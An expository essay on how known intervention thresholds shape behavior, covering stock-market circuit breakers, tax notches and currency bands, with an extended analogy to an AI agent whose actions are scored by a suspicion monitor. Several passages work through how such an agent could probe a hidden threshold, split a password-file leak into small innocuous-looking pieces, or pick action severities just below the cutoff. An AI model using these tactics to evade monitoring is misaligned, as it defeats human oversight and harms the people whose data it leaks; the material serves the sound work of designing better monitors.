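# Do known intervention thresholds change behavior near the threshold?

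## Intervention thresholds and the ways behavior can change near them

An intervention threshold is a set value of a measured quantity, called the trigger variable, at which an overseer steps in. Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices have fallen by a published percentage. Tax offices audit firms with revenue above a certain level, and companies that run AI systems can send an action to a human reviewer when a monitoring program gives it a high enough suspicion score.

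Such rules are easy to run and explain, but people can plan around them. As the trigger variable nears the threshold, those who know the threshold or can work it out may rush toward it, back away from it, or settle just below it. The difference matters to the overseer. A halt meant to calm a falling market does harm if fear of the halt speeds the fall, and a monitor that stops only actions scoring 80 or more is little use against a system that can keep its harmful actions at 79.

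### The US market-wide halt

A circuit breaker is an exchange rule that stops or restricts trading when prices move by a set amount. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) traces the practice to the crash of October 1987, after which exchanges and regulators wanted a way to interrupt panics. US exchanges adopted their first market-wide rule in 1988 and began piloting the present design in 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, made the rule permanent in its March 2022 *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of a Proposed Rule Change*.

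The trigger for market-wide circuit breakers is the fall in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, since the previous day's close. The New York Stock Exchange's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives three thresholds.

| Level | Fall since the previous close | What it triggers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m., once a day |
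| 2 | 13% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m., once a day |
| 3 | 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day | At any time in the trading day |

The markets convert these percentages into index points each day. If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, today's thresholds are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800, and anyone following the index can see how close it is to each one. The halt covers both stocks and stock options. While it lasts, traders cannot sell immediately, but they can cancel orders or enter new ones for the reopening auction, which gathers the waiting orders in each stock and executes them at a single price.

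How close an index is to triggering a halt depends on the time of day as well as the price. At 3:24 p.m., an index that is down 6.9 percent is just short of the 7 percent threshold for a Level 1 halt. Two minutes later, its nearest threshold is a 20 percent decline, because Levels 1 and 2 have lapsed for the day. The nearest threshold also changes after a Level 1 halt. If the index recovers and then falls to 7 percent below the previous close again, trading does not stop, and the next threshold is 13 percent below that close.

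The rule halted trading four times in March 2020 and remains in force. NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) announced an April 2026 test of Levels 1 and 2 for member firms. US exchanges are about to extend trading to 23 hours a day, and MIAX Pearl (2026), one of the smaller exchanges, has filed to change how trading resumes after a Level 3 halt.

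### Other kinds of circuit breaker

A trading halt temporarily suspends trading in one security or the whole market. Countries set their own thresholds for halts. On July 13, 2026, the Korea Exchange stopped trading in the shares of its main index, the KOSPI, for 20 minutes after the index fell more than 8 percent, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

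A price limit, by contrast, forbids trades outside a band around a reference price but lets trading continue inside it. Sifat and Mohamad find that regulators in emerging markets favor limits more than other regulators do, apparently because those markets have many inexperienced investors. The United States will soon use one too. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets bands for the new overnight session, which exchanges expect to open on December 6, 2026. The two reference prices are the official close and the last ordinary-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m., and the band runs from 20 percent below the lower price to 20 percent above the higher one. A stock that closed at $50 and last traded at $52 in the evening can therefore trade overnight at anything from $40 to $62.40. MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all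 day long* (2026) explains that the stock keeps trading when it reaches the edge of the band, with no automatic pause, but an order priced outside the band will not go through. A shareholder who wants to sell at the lower edge may therefore find no buyers.

Many European exchanges prefer a volatility interruption, which replaces continuous trading with a short auction when the next trade would fall outside a set range. The US rule for single stocks, Limit Up-Limit Down, combines the types. The SEC's investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* describes a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes, with a width that depends on the stock's price and class. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not come back within 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. Sifat and Mohamad suggest this can count as a volatility interruption.

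Some halts have no threshold. In the overnight session, the exchange that lists a stock may halt trading in it at its own discretion, for instance when orders keep arriving outside the band. Traders can guess that such a halt is coming, but they have no published number to measure how close it is.

### A monitor that scores an AI system's actions

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or running commands. Suppose a company uses one to maintain its software. A second program, the monitor, checks each action before it takes effect and gives it a suspicion score from 0 (plainly harmless) to 100 (plainly harmful). The company sets the monitor threshold at 80. The agent renames a test file, and the action scores 3 and runs. The agent then tries to send a file of passwords to an outside address. This action scores 96, so it is held for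 a person to review.

This rule has the same form as the market-wide halt. The overseer picks a trigger variable x and a threshold T, and steps in whenever x ≥ T. For the halt, x is the percentage fall in the index and T is 7. For the monitor, x is the score of one action and T is 80.

Exchanges publish T, while the company may well keep it secret. An agent can still narrow down a secret threshold by observing which of its actions run and which are refused, or by drawing on what it has read about how companies usually build such monitors.

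### Magnet effect, holding back and bunching

The magnet effect is the claim that a nearby circuit breaker makes prices move toward it faster than they otherwise would. Supposedly, traders who fear being locked in by a halt sell earlier, and the extra selling helps trigger the halt. Sifat and Mohamad point out that if this happens, the rule contributes to the problem it is meant to prevent.

Magnet effects are hard to demonstrate, mainly because this requires comparing the actual fall in prices with the fall that would have happened had the threshold been farther away or absent, which nobody can observe. When prices plunge past a 7 percent threshold, the bad news that had already pushed them down 6 percent may have caused the rest of the fall. Market-wide halts are also extremely rare, so most researchers have studied single stocks or futures instead.

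Some traders instead hold back, trading less aggressively near a threshold to avoid triggering it. A pension fund selling a large block of shares may see that its own orders would push the stock to the edge of its price band, and so sell in smaller pieces or wait until the afternoon. If enough traders do this, prices move more slowly as they approach the threshold. Haste and holding back can occur in the same stock in the same minute, in which case the price record shows only their net effect. A finding of "no magnet effect" may therefore mean that nobody reacted or that the reactions canceled out.

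Bunching is an excess of cases just on the untouched side of a threshold, usually with a gap on the other side. Investigators look for it by counting the cases on each side. For example, a tax office might give closer scrutiny to every firm with revenue of $10 million or more. Based on the numbers of somewhat smaller and larger firms, one would expect about 250 firms between $9.9 million and $10 million and about 250 between $10 million and $10.1 million. If the returns show 400 in the lower band and 100 in the upper one, firms have probably been arranging to stay under the threshold.

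### Who moves the trigger variable

Almost everyone who trades moves the market price only slightly. US investors traded 19.375 billion shares on February 28, 2020, a very busy day, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges and their industry advisers. A person selling 1,000 shares that day would have accounted for about one part in 19 million of the volume. Whether that person sells or waits has practically no effect on whether a trading halt occurs, but it determines whether they still hold the shares if one does.

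Suppose being locked in by a halt would cost this shareholder $500, because prices will probably be lower at the reopening, while selling in a hurry would cost $100 through a worse price. When the chance of a halt is 10 percent, the expected loss from waiting is $50, so waiting is cheaper. When the index has fallen further and the chance has risen to 40 percent, the expected loss is $200 and the shareholder sells. Others who have made the same calculation also sell, and their combined selling pushes the index toward the halt they all wanted to escape. None of them could prevent the halt, so each did best by selling before it happened.

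The monitored agent's situation is different because the score depends on its own action, and no crowd is pushing that score upward. If it can rework an action so that the score drops from 85 to 79, it avoids an otherwise certain review. It gains nothing by rushing, since staying below the threshold gets it everything it wanted. But the agent may not know exactly how the monitor will score a given action, so a careful agent would leave itself a margin. Cases would then be spread out below the threshold instead of clustered right against it.

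The magnet effect is therefore not itself evidence of bunching, because it brings more cases across the threshold, while bunching keeps cases from crossing. Proof that shareholders rush to trade before a halt would not show that AI systems will cluster just below a monitor threshold, and proof that shareholders don't would not be reassuring about AI systems. Market evidence can show more generally that people notice thresholds and act on them.

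A market participant can sometimes move the trigger variable alone, and monitored agents can sometimes share one. In a thinly traded stock, one fund's order may be enough to move the price to the edge of the band, which gives the fund the same reason for restraint as a monitored agent. A company might also shut down a whole fleet of agents once their combined alarms for the day pass some total. An agent that expected the shutdown and wanted to finish something first would then have the same reason to hurry as a small shareholder.

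### Restraint and altered measurement

A case can end up just below a threshold in two ways. In the tax example, a firm that reports revenue of $9.95 million may have turned a customer away in December, so that it really did less business. Or it may have made the sale and left the invoice out of its books, in which case the tax office receives the same figure.

An AI agent with a score of 79 raises the same doubt. Perhaps it considered sending out the whole password file but decided against it because of the monitor. If so, the threshold deterred the agent and prevented harm without anyone having to step in. Or perhaps it sent the file in a dozen small pieces under dull file names, each of which the monitor rated as tolerable. Then the agent still leaked the whole file, but got a lower score.

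Counting cases on either side of the threshold cannot distinguish real changes in conduct from changes only in the measured value, because both produce the same cluster just below it. An investigator needs a second measure of the conduct that does not feed into the trigger variable. A tax office can compare returns with bank records, and a company can check which data actually left its network, regardless of the monitor's score. Without such a check, bunching shows that the threshold influenced somebody, but not whether the influence was good.

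Real restraint can also be unwelcome. A firm that stops growing at $9.95 million breaks no law, but the economy loses the sales. An agent with no bad intentions may avoid a useful repair because it would look suspicious.

### False alarms and misses

Every threshold trades false alarms (interventions in cases that did not need one) against misses (cases that needed an intervention and did not get one), because harmless and harmful cases overlap on any practical measure.

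Suppose the company's agent takes 10,000 actions in a week and 20 of them are harmful. With the threshold at 80, the monitor misses 5 of the harmful actions and raises 100 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 60 reduces the misses to 1 but increases the false alarms to 900, which may be more than the reviewers can read carefully. Raising it to 95 reduces the false alarms to 10 but increases the misses to 14. No setting removes both kinds of error, so the best choice depends on how bad a miss is compared with losing an hour of a reviewer's time.

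Exchanges face the same tradeoff, and people also disagree about which halts were false alarms. A pause may help if prices fall 7 percent out of panic, but critics of circuit breakers argue that a halt only delays the new price if they fall because companies have become less valuable. The MWCB Working Group considered lowering the Level 1 trigger from 7 percent to 5 percent but decided against it, citing the industry's earlier experience with triggers that were too low.

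These calculations treat the scores as fixed. If the agent learns that the threshold is 80, it might rework 10 of the 15 harmful actions that the monitor would have caught so that they score in the seventies. Misses would then rise from 5 to 15. False alarms would stay at 100, so reviewers would see the week's total alarms fall from 115 to 105.

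## Models of a market approaching a known trading halt

Economists can run a model of the same market with and without a halt rule and attribute the difference to the rule, which they can't do with a price record. The result depends on what they assume about the traders. In most of these models, traders who foresee a halt push the price toward it. In a well-known model of exchange rates, however, traders who foresee an intervention hold the price back.

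### Selling early for fear of being locked in

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, formally modeled the magnet effect. In the model, traders have to trade for reasons of their own, such as raising cash. The prospect of a halt makes them trade sooner, when fewer people are ready to take the other side, so the price moves more.

A hypothetical fund has to sell 100,000 shares today and can divide them between the morning and the afternoon. Every 1,000 shares it sells in a session lowers the price of all its shares in that session by 1 cent, and the price recovers over lunch. The cheapest plan is to sell 50,000 shares in each session, which lowers the price by 50 cents each time. The plan changes if a halt may cancel the afternoon session and every unsold share would cost the fund $2.80. With a 20 percent chance of a halt, the cheapest plan is to sell 60,000 shares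 in the morning. With a 50 percent chance, it is to sell 80,000, which lowers the morning price by 80 cents. This larger fall brings the price closer to the threshold and makes a halt even more likely.

Subrahmanyam also considered a halt that covers two markets for the same asset, a large one and a smaller "satellite". As traders move to the satellite, prices there become more volatile, while the main market becomes calmer but harder to trade in. Someone who measured volatility only in the main market could conclude that the rule was working.

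Traders rush to trade before a halt only if they cannot wait until the next day, hurried orders move the price, and they can see the halt coming.

### Halts that traders cannot foresee

Subrahmanyam questioned whether traders should be able to predict a halt. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, his 2012 review for the British government, draws on his 1995 paper about rules and discretion. A rule based on price alone cannot distinguish a temporary shortage of buyers, which is a good reason to stop trading, from a real loss of value, which is not. Officials who decide case by case can consider other evidence. Their judgment also makes halts less predictable, so traders have less reason to rush to trade at any particular price. But investors may come to fear arbitrary halts and lose trust in the exchange. He thought a rarely used discretionary power might be better than an automatic trigger.

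Subrahmanyam (1997), in *The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading*, studied traders with private information whose orders are large enough to trigger a halt. Such a trader would normally place one big order before the news gets out. Close to a threshold, that order could stop the market, so the trader places a smaller one. Market makers, the dealers who quote buying and selling prices, lose money to informed traders and make up for it by widening the gap between the two prices. When informed traders shrink their orders, the gap on small orders widens too. Small investors, whom regulators wanted to protect, then pay more to trade, even on days without a halt. Randomizing the rule reduces this problem because informed traders are less able to predict which orders will trigger a halt.

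A random threshold therefore weakens both the crowd's rush to sell and the large trader's caution, but it does not necessarily remove either. If an exchange drew each day's threshold at random from between 5 and 9 percent, a decline that deepened from 4 to 6 percent would still make a halt much more likely. Nervous shareholders would still want to sell, though their selling would probably start earlier and build more gradually. Letting officials decide when to halt trading can weaken these effects more than a random threshold does, but only if the officials actually consider something other than the price.

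### Why the pessimists set the price at a halt

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found a magnet effect in a model market where nobody panics or has private information. Investors in the model trade only because they disagree about what a stock is worth. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) worked through the model in an earlier draft with the same title.

The model covers one stock on one day. Let D be the stock's fundamental value, which random news moves up and down with volatility σ, and let S be its price. If only optimists owned the stock, its price would be S_A. If only pessimists did, it would be a lower price, S_B. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares, and the pessimists sell short, meaning that they sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. As long as there is no halt rule, the price is an average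 of the two valuations, weighted by each group's share of total wealth, w_A and w_B:

1/S = w_A/S_A + w_B/S_B

Now add a rule that closes the stock market for the rest of the day once the price has fallen by a set percentage. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares can normally sell a few whenever the price slips. During a closure they cannot, and bad enough news could wipe them out. The investors in the model will not accept any risk of ruin, so the optimists pay off their loans before the closure, and the pessimists buy back the shares they sold short. Somebody still has to own every share. The optimists can no longer buy more than their own wealth will pay for, so the price has to fall until the pessimists are willing to put all their money into the stock. The closing price is therefore the lower of the two valuations:

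S = min(S_A, S_B)

At the moment of a halt, the price equals the pessimists' valuation, however little of the wealth they own. Suppose optimists value the stock at $100 and own 75 percent of the wealth, while pessimists value it at $98.50. Given the same news, the price is about $99.62 without a halt rule and $98.50 at the moment of a halt.

Optimists who see the halt coming cut their holdings in advance, and their selling gradually moves the price toward the pessimists' valuation. Bad news near the threshold thus lowers the price in two ways. It reduces the fundamental value, and it also reduces what investors will pay for each dollar of that value. If e is the percentage by which S/D falls when D falls by 1 percent, the volatility of the price is

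σ_S = σ × (1 + e)

Far above the threshold e is close to zero, and it grows as the price comes down.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang calculated the effect for a turbulent market, with fundamental volatility of 3 percent a day, a threshold 5 percent below the opening price, and optimists who start with 90 percent of the wealth. Without a halt rule, price volatility peaked at about 3.2 percent. With the rule, it reached 6 percent at the threshold if the price got there a quarter of the way through the day. In that case e is 1, and news that takes 1 percent off the fundamental value takes 2 percent off the price. Three quarters of the way through the day, volatility at the threshold was only 4.5 percent, because a later halt is less dangerous to investors, who are unable to trade for a shorter time.

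To measure the magnet effect, the draft compares the probability of reaching the threshold within the next 10, 30 or 90 minutes with and without the rule. The rule makes almost no difference while the price is far from the threshold. The gap widens as the price approaches, then closes at the very end, when the price is almost certain to reach the threshold anyway. The rule makes the price more likely to hit the threshold by widening its swings, not by dragging it steadily downward. The true expected return actually rises over most of the approach, since optimists want a higher return for holding a riskier stock. A researcher who looks only for a steady slide toward the threshold could miss this kind of magnet effect.

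The published version also predicts that trading surges near the threshold and that returns skew toward large falls. Chen and colleagues tested both predictions on futures data. They found that a halt rule makes investors worse off overall when they trade mainly to share risk, but can make them better off when many are gambling on mistaken beliefs, because it stops those investors from losing more.

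These results imply that regulators will underestimate how often a new 5 percent threshold will halt trading if they count how often prices fell by 5 percent before the rule existed. The error is larger for tighter thresholds. Chen told MIT's Betsy Vereckey, for her article *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that regulators should set wider thresholds in markets where fundamental values are more volatile.

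### Assumptions that could reverse the result

In this model, the market stays closed until the end of the day, as it does in a US Level 3 halt. A 15-minute halt exposes investors to much less news, so its effect should be smaller, as the effect of closures late in the day is in the model.

The direction of the effect on volatility also changes if the threshold lies above the price. Chen and colleagues added a second halt, triggered by a 5 percent rise. Investors also dislike being locked in after a rise, and the pessimists again set the closing price. But a lower valuation now works against the price movement, so volatility falls as the price nears the upper threshold.

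A more troubling reversal can occur when the stock's possible losses are limited. In the main model, the stock could lose any amount of its value during a closure, so optimists give up all their borrowing. The draft also includes a version with 500 discrete steps, in which the stock can lose at most about half of its value in a day, so optimists can safely keep some borrowed money. When optimists began with 30 or 60 percent of the wealth, the halt still lowered prices and raised volatility. When they began with 90 percent, it raised prices and lowered volatility, because they were rich enough to hold all of the stock through the closure and their high valuation set the price.

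The doubling of volatility in the main model also assumes that 90 percent figure. The effect in that model is strongest when pessimists own very little, because the price then has the furthest to fall when they take over. The largest predicted effects therefore come from the case in which a limit on bad news reverses the sign. Chen, Petukhov and Wang concluded that their results are robust as long as the optimists' share of wealth is not too high.

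### Traders who look ahead and traders who do not

Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2024), in *Price dynamics with circuit breakers*, modeled the feedback between expectations and prices more directly. Let p be the probability that the price will reach the threshold during the trading session. Investors' view of p affects the price, and the behavior of the price determines p:

expected chance of a halt, p → price movements → chance of a halt, p

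The model couples a stochastic differential equation, which describes random movement from one instant to the next, with an integral equation, because each depends on the other. In the solution, volatility is higher before the trigger point, and the threshold attracts the price. Lera and colleagues also tried triggering the halt at a set level of volatility instead of a set price, and found that this reduces the extra volatility.

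This loop never starts if traders do not look ahead. Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, simulated 1,000 traders who act on a stock's fundamental value, its recent trend and chance, and who ignore an approaching halt. Mizuta and Yagi then added a burst of mistaken sell orders for the stock, which was worth 10,000. Under the loosest halt rules, the price fell by an average of 2,054. When a move of 100 within 10,000 time steps stopped trading, the price fell by only 315, because many of the mistaken orders would have arrived during the pause.

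They limit their conclusions to mistaken orders in single stocks. The simulation cannot show whether real traders look ahead, but it does show what a halt can achieve when nobody trades early to avoid it. Any magnet effect has to be weighed against that benefit.

### Halts that prevent runs, and halts that start them

Chen and colleagues assume a market that works well, so a halt has little to fix. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, instead model a market prone to runs, in which people sell because they fear that others will sell first. A shock may force investors to sell in either of two periods. A market maker buys the shares but pays less as more orders arrive, and investors don't know their place in the queue. Some therefore sell in the first period even though no shock has hit them.

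In a simple example, ten funds each hold one block of shares worth $100. The first block sold fetches $99, the second $98, and so on down to $90, and the price does not recover between the early and late periods. If all ten funds wait and the shock comes, they get $94.50 on average. A fund that sells early on its own gets $99. When the chance of a late shock is 10 percent, waiting is worth $99.45 on average, so nobody sells early. At 30 percent, two of the ten funds do best by selling early, and at 45 percent six do. If the shock comes, selling early only changes which funds get the better prices, and if it does not, the early sellers have accepted less than $100 for shares they did not need to sell.

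A halt in the early period could prevent these needless sales, but a regulator may be unable to distinguish them from sales by investors who have already been hit by a shock and have good reason to trade. In the model by Bongaerts and colleagues, the best threshold therefore depends on how likely a shock is now and how likely one is later. It should be loose if a shock now is likely, so that necessary trades can go through, and tight if a later shock is moderately likely. When a later shock is possible but unlikely, however, a very tight threshold encourages precautionary early selling, because it stops trading before the price has fallen far and so limits what an early seller can lose. Bongaerts and colleagues also identify conditions in which there should be no circuit breaker.

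*Circuit Breakers and Market Runs* (Draus and Van Achter, 2012), an early version of the model, includes a case closer to Subrahmanyam's. Early selling is too light to trigger the halt, but selling after a late shock would trigger it, so investors who expect to be shut out sell more in the early period. In the example of the ten funds, suppose trading stops once the price reaches $95, and a fund that needs cash but cannot sell is left with the equivalent of $70. A shock would leave half the funds stuck, so the average result after one falls from $94.50 to $83.50. With a 10 percent chance of a shock, waiting is now worth $98.35, less than the $99 from selling early, so the funds have a reason to sell early that they did not have without the halt rule.

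Draus and Van Achter get the opposite outcome when the threshold is in the middle of the range and the expected loss from a shock is larger. Many investors would like to sell early, but their orders would trigger the halt, so they sell only when they need to. The halt can prevent a run or start one, depending on which period it interrupts.

### A band that holds the price back

Some central banks promise to keep their currency within a band, called a target zone, by buying or selling it at the edges. *Target Zones and Exchange Rate Dynamics* (Krugman, 1988) showed that this promise steadies the exchange rate inside the band even when the bank is not buying or selling.

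Let s be the exchange rate and k the fundamentals that drive it, such as the money supply. Traders also care about where the rate is heading:

s = k + γ × (expected rate of change of s)

γ measures how strongly expectations affect today's exchange rate. Suppose a currency has weakened almost to the edge of its band. The central bank will not let it weaken past that edge, so on average traders expect a recovery. They buy the currency now, which keeps it stronger than its fundamentals alone would.

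The same forces can be put as a multiplier on news. If k moves at random without a trend, and the bank steps in when k reaches −K or K, then a small change in k changes the exchange rate by this many times as much:

1 − cosh(ρk)/cosh(ρK), where ρ = √(2/(γσ²))

Here σ is the volatility of k, and cosh is a U-shaped function with a minimum of 1 at zero. If ρK is 2, the multiplier is 0.73 in the middle of the band, 0.59 halfway to the edge and 0 at the edge. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the comparable multiplier rose to 2 at the threshold.

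A rate that moves slowly near the edges should spend much of its time there. *Can one hear the shape of a target zone?* (2020) explains that this prediction depends on traders having perfect confidence in the bank. Most tests rejected the model, and actual rates tended to cluster in the middle of their bands. *Currency target zone modeling* (2015) finds that the model better fits the Swiss National Bank's floor of 1.20 francs per euro, where constant pressure held the rate close to the edge for long periods. The bank abandoned the floor on January 15, 2015, and a chart in *On the Singular Control of Exchange Rates* (2017) shows the exchange rate changing abruptly afterward.

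Even a little doubt about a central bank's promise to defend a floor can reverse the promise's effect. Suppose the euro is at a floor of 1.20 francs, and traders expect it to rise to 1.21 if the bank defends the floor but fall to 1.00 if the bank abandons it. With a 5 percent chance that the bank abandons the floor, the expected gain is 0.0095 francs per euro and the expected loss is 0.01. Holding euros then loses money on average, so traders have a reason to sell as the rate approaches the floor.

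### What decides the direction

*Trigger Strategies and Price Dynamics in Equity and Foreign Exchange Markets* (1987) uses the same framework for portfolio insurance, in which investors automatically sell stocks once prices fall to a set level, and for central banks' defense of an exchange-rate band. Both involve a known price at which somebody will act, and it matters to other traders whether that action will support the price or push it down further.

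Whether a known trading halt speeds up or slows a fall depends on how the price traders expect at the threshold compares with the price the same news would produce without the rule. If the rule lowers the expected price, traders sell in advance and the fall speeds up. If it raises the expected price, they have reason to hold or buy, and the fall slows. A halt takes away the chance to trade, which makes a stock less attractive to own, whereas a central bank that defends a currency band adds a buyer to the market. If the bank's own currency is rising, as the Swiss franc was, it can print the money it spends. To support a falling currency, it has to spend foreign reserves, which can run out, so traders have more reason to doubt its promise.

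A halt could also support prices. Subrahmanyam's 2012 review describes models by Greenwald and Stein and by Kodres and O'Brien in which informed traders leave when prices are volatile, because they cannot tell what price their orders will get. Gathering orders during a pause can bring those traders back. A pause also gives investors who have borrowed money time to find cash, so their brokers do not have to sell their shares. If shareholders expect more buyers at the reopening, they have less reason to sell before the halt.

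Even when a halt brings no support, small shareholders act hastily and large traders hold back, with opposing effects. These models treat the two groups separately, so they do not predict how the price will move when both own the same stock.

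## Models of one agent facing a published, hidden or random threshold

A small shareholder cannot prevent a trading halt, so outcomes in the market models depend on what traders expect everyone else to do. An agent that controls its own trigger variable only has to decide how close to the threshold to go. That decision depends on what it knows about the threshold and what it loses by crossing it.

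### Who moves down to a notch and who stays above it

Economists have studied published thresholds most thoroughly in taxation. In *Buenas notches*, Slemrod (2013) calls a tax rule a "notch" if a small change in behavior causes a sudden jump in the tax owed. Suppose a country taxes a person's whole income at 10 percent if it is $100,000 or less, and at 12 percent if it is more. Someone who earns $100,000 keeps $90,000, while someone who earns $101,000 keeps only $88,880. Take-home pay doesn't get back to $90,000 until income reaches about $102,273. Anyone who earns between $100,000 and that amount could work less and keep more money by earning $100,000 instead.

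Some people who would earn more than $102,273 also move down, because the extra pay is no longer worth the effort. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, calculated how far up this reaches. In their model, a person with earning capacity n chooses an income z to maximize

take-home pay − n/(1 + 1/e) × (z/n)^(1 + 1/e)

The second term is the effort of earning z. The elasticity e measures how strongly people respond to tax. If they keep 1 percent more of each extra dollar, they earn e percent more.

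The highest earner who moves down, called the marginal buncher, is indifferent between the threshold and the best income above it. Let t be the lower tax rate, Δt the increase at the threshold, and d the marginal buncher's drop in income as a fraction of the threshold. Setting the two utilities equal gives

1/(1 + d) − e/(1 + e) × (1/(1 + d))^(1 + 1/e) = 1/(1 + e) × (1 − Δt/(1 − t))^(1 + e)

If e is 0.2, d is about 0.112. Everyone who would have earned between $100,000 and about $111,200 under a flat 10 percent tax now earns exactly $100,000. The marginal buncher's best alternative is to earn about $110,700, so the model predicts a gap in the income distribution between $100,000 and that amount. If each $1,000 band of income would otherwise have contained 50 people, about 560 extra people bunch at the threshold.

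The gap above a real threshold is seldom empty. People with a lower elasticity stay above the threshold once they are past $102,273, because they mind the extra effort less. Others don't know about the notch or can't easily change their income. Kleven and Waseem separate these groups by looking at the range between $100,000 and $102,273, where staying makes no sense for anybody. If 70 percent of the people expected in that range are still there, they are staying for some reason other than preference, and only about 30 percent are free to respond. Observed bunching would then be about 168 people, and dividing by 0.3 gives the 560 who would move if everyone were free to respond. The published version, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, relies on this combination of bunching and missing cases. The correction is probably too small, since people farther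 above the threshold gain less by moving and so have less reason to do it. It still matters in practice, because at least half of the people in the range where staying makes no sense stayed there in the Pakistani tax records that Kleven and Waseem used.

### A published threshold and a random one

The penalty for crossing a monitor threshold is usually larger than the penalty for crossing a tax notch. The taxpayer above the notch keeps 88 percent of the income, but an agent whose action the monitor blocks may keep nothing.

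Suppose an agent can choose an act of any severity x from 0 to 100, and the monitor's score equals the severity. If the act gets through, the agent gains x. If the monitor catches it, the agent gains nothing and loses 20. With a published threshold of 60, the monitor catches every act from 60 up, so the agent's best choice is a severity just under 60, which rounds to 60.

Now let the overseer draw a new threshold for every act, with all values from a to b equally likely, and let the agent know a and b but not the draw. An act of severity x within that range has a chance of (x − a)/(b − a) of being at or above the threshold. The agent's expected gain is

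V(x) = x × (b − x)/(b − a) − 20 × (x − a)/(b − a)

The slope of this function is

V′(x) = (b − 20 − 2x)/(b − a)

which is zero at x = (b − 20)/2. If that point lies below a, the expected gain falls across the whole range, and the agent does best to stay at the bottom of it. The agent therefore chooses whichever is larger, a or (b − 20)/2.

For a draw from 40 to 80, (b − 20)/2 is 30, which is below the range, so the agent chooses 40 and runs no risk. For a draw from 30 to 90, the formula gives 35, so the agent chooses 35 and accepts a risk of 5/60, or 1 in 12. Its expected gain is 35 × 11/12 − 20/12, or about 30.4, slightly more than the 30 it could get without risk.

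A fixed threshold of 40 would also keep the agent from scoring above 40, but it would raise more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 harmless acts a week have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The fixed threshold flags all 400 acts that score between 40 and 80, while the random threshold flags about 200 of them, because an act scoring 50 has a 25 percent chance of being flagged and one scoring 70 has a 75 percent chance. Both rules flag the 200 harmless acts that score above 80.

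| Threshold | Severity the agent chooses | Risk it accepts | Its expected gain | Harmless acts flagged per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 400 |
| Fixed at 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 600 |
| Drawn from 40 to 80 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 400 |
| Drawn from 30 to 90 | 35 | 1 in 12 | 30.4 | 400 |
| Drawn from 20 to 100 | 40 | 1 in 4 | 25 | 400 |

Drawing the threshold at random from 40 to 80 thus deters as well as a fixed threshold of 40 and raises no more false alarms than a fixed threshold of 60. The comparison with 60 is less favorable if low scores are more common than high ones, as they probably are for most monitors. If the number of harmless acts falls steadily from a score of 40 to zero at 80, the random threshold flags a third of the harmless acts in that range, while a fixed threshold of 60 flags a quarter.

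Widening the range lowers the agent's choice only up to a point. Among draws centered on 60, the choice is lowest, at about 33, when the range runs from about 33 to 87. With a wider range, staying at the bottom, where the agent is never caught, earns so little that it risks going higher. When the threshold is drawn from 20 to 100, the agent chooses 40 and the monitor catches a quarter of those acts. Whether this is worse for the overseer depends on whether a failed attempt still does harm.

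Randomizing the threshold makes actions below the old threshold riskier and actions above it safer. In this example, the agent had been able to do anything under 60 without penalty, so it becomes more cautious. Subrahmanyam's random halts had the opposite effect on large traders, who placed bigger orders when they were no longer sure that a big order would stop the market.

Drawing the threshold at random also helps only against agents that think ahead. An agent that attempts an act of severity 50 regardless of the rule gets past a threshold drawn from 40 to 80 three times in four, while a fixed threshold of 40 would stop it every time.

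### Noise in the score

An agent may know the threshold exactly but not know what score its act will get. Suppose the threshold is 60, and the score is the true severity plus an error that is equally likely to be anything from −20 to 20. An act of severity x then scores 60 or more with probability (x − 40)/40. The formula is the same as for a threshold drawn from 40 to 80, so the agent again chooses 40, leaving a margin of 20 points. If the error is at most 5 points either way, it chooses 55.

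Agents that differ in how well they can predict their scores will stop at different distances from the threshold. Kleven and Waseem expect the same of taxpayers who cannot control their income precisely. An investigator who looks only for a spike just under 60 could miss agents that stop at 55 or 40 because of the threshold.

The agent keeps this margin only while it can't predict the monitor's error. If the monitor always gives lower scores to files with dull names, an agent that discovers the pattern no longer faces noise from that source and can move back up toward 60. This can't happen with a threshold that is drawn afresh each time, because it has no pattern to discover.

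### Sticking to the random rule

When the threshold is drawn at random from 40 to 80, the agent stays just under 40, so every flag the monitor raises is a false alarm. An overseer who notices this will be tempted to stop reviewing the flags or to raise the range. If the overseer does either and the agent finds out, the agent will commit more severe acts.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) proves results for a general version of this problem. Strategic classification is the study of rules for sorting people who can change their data to get a better result. Most of its examples concern applicants trying to get above a threshold, for instance for a loan or a university place. An agent trying to stay below a threshold faces the same problem with the direction reversed.

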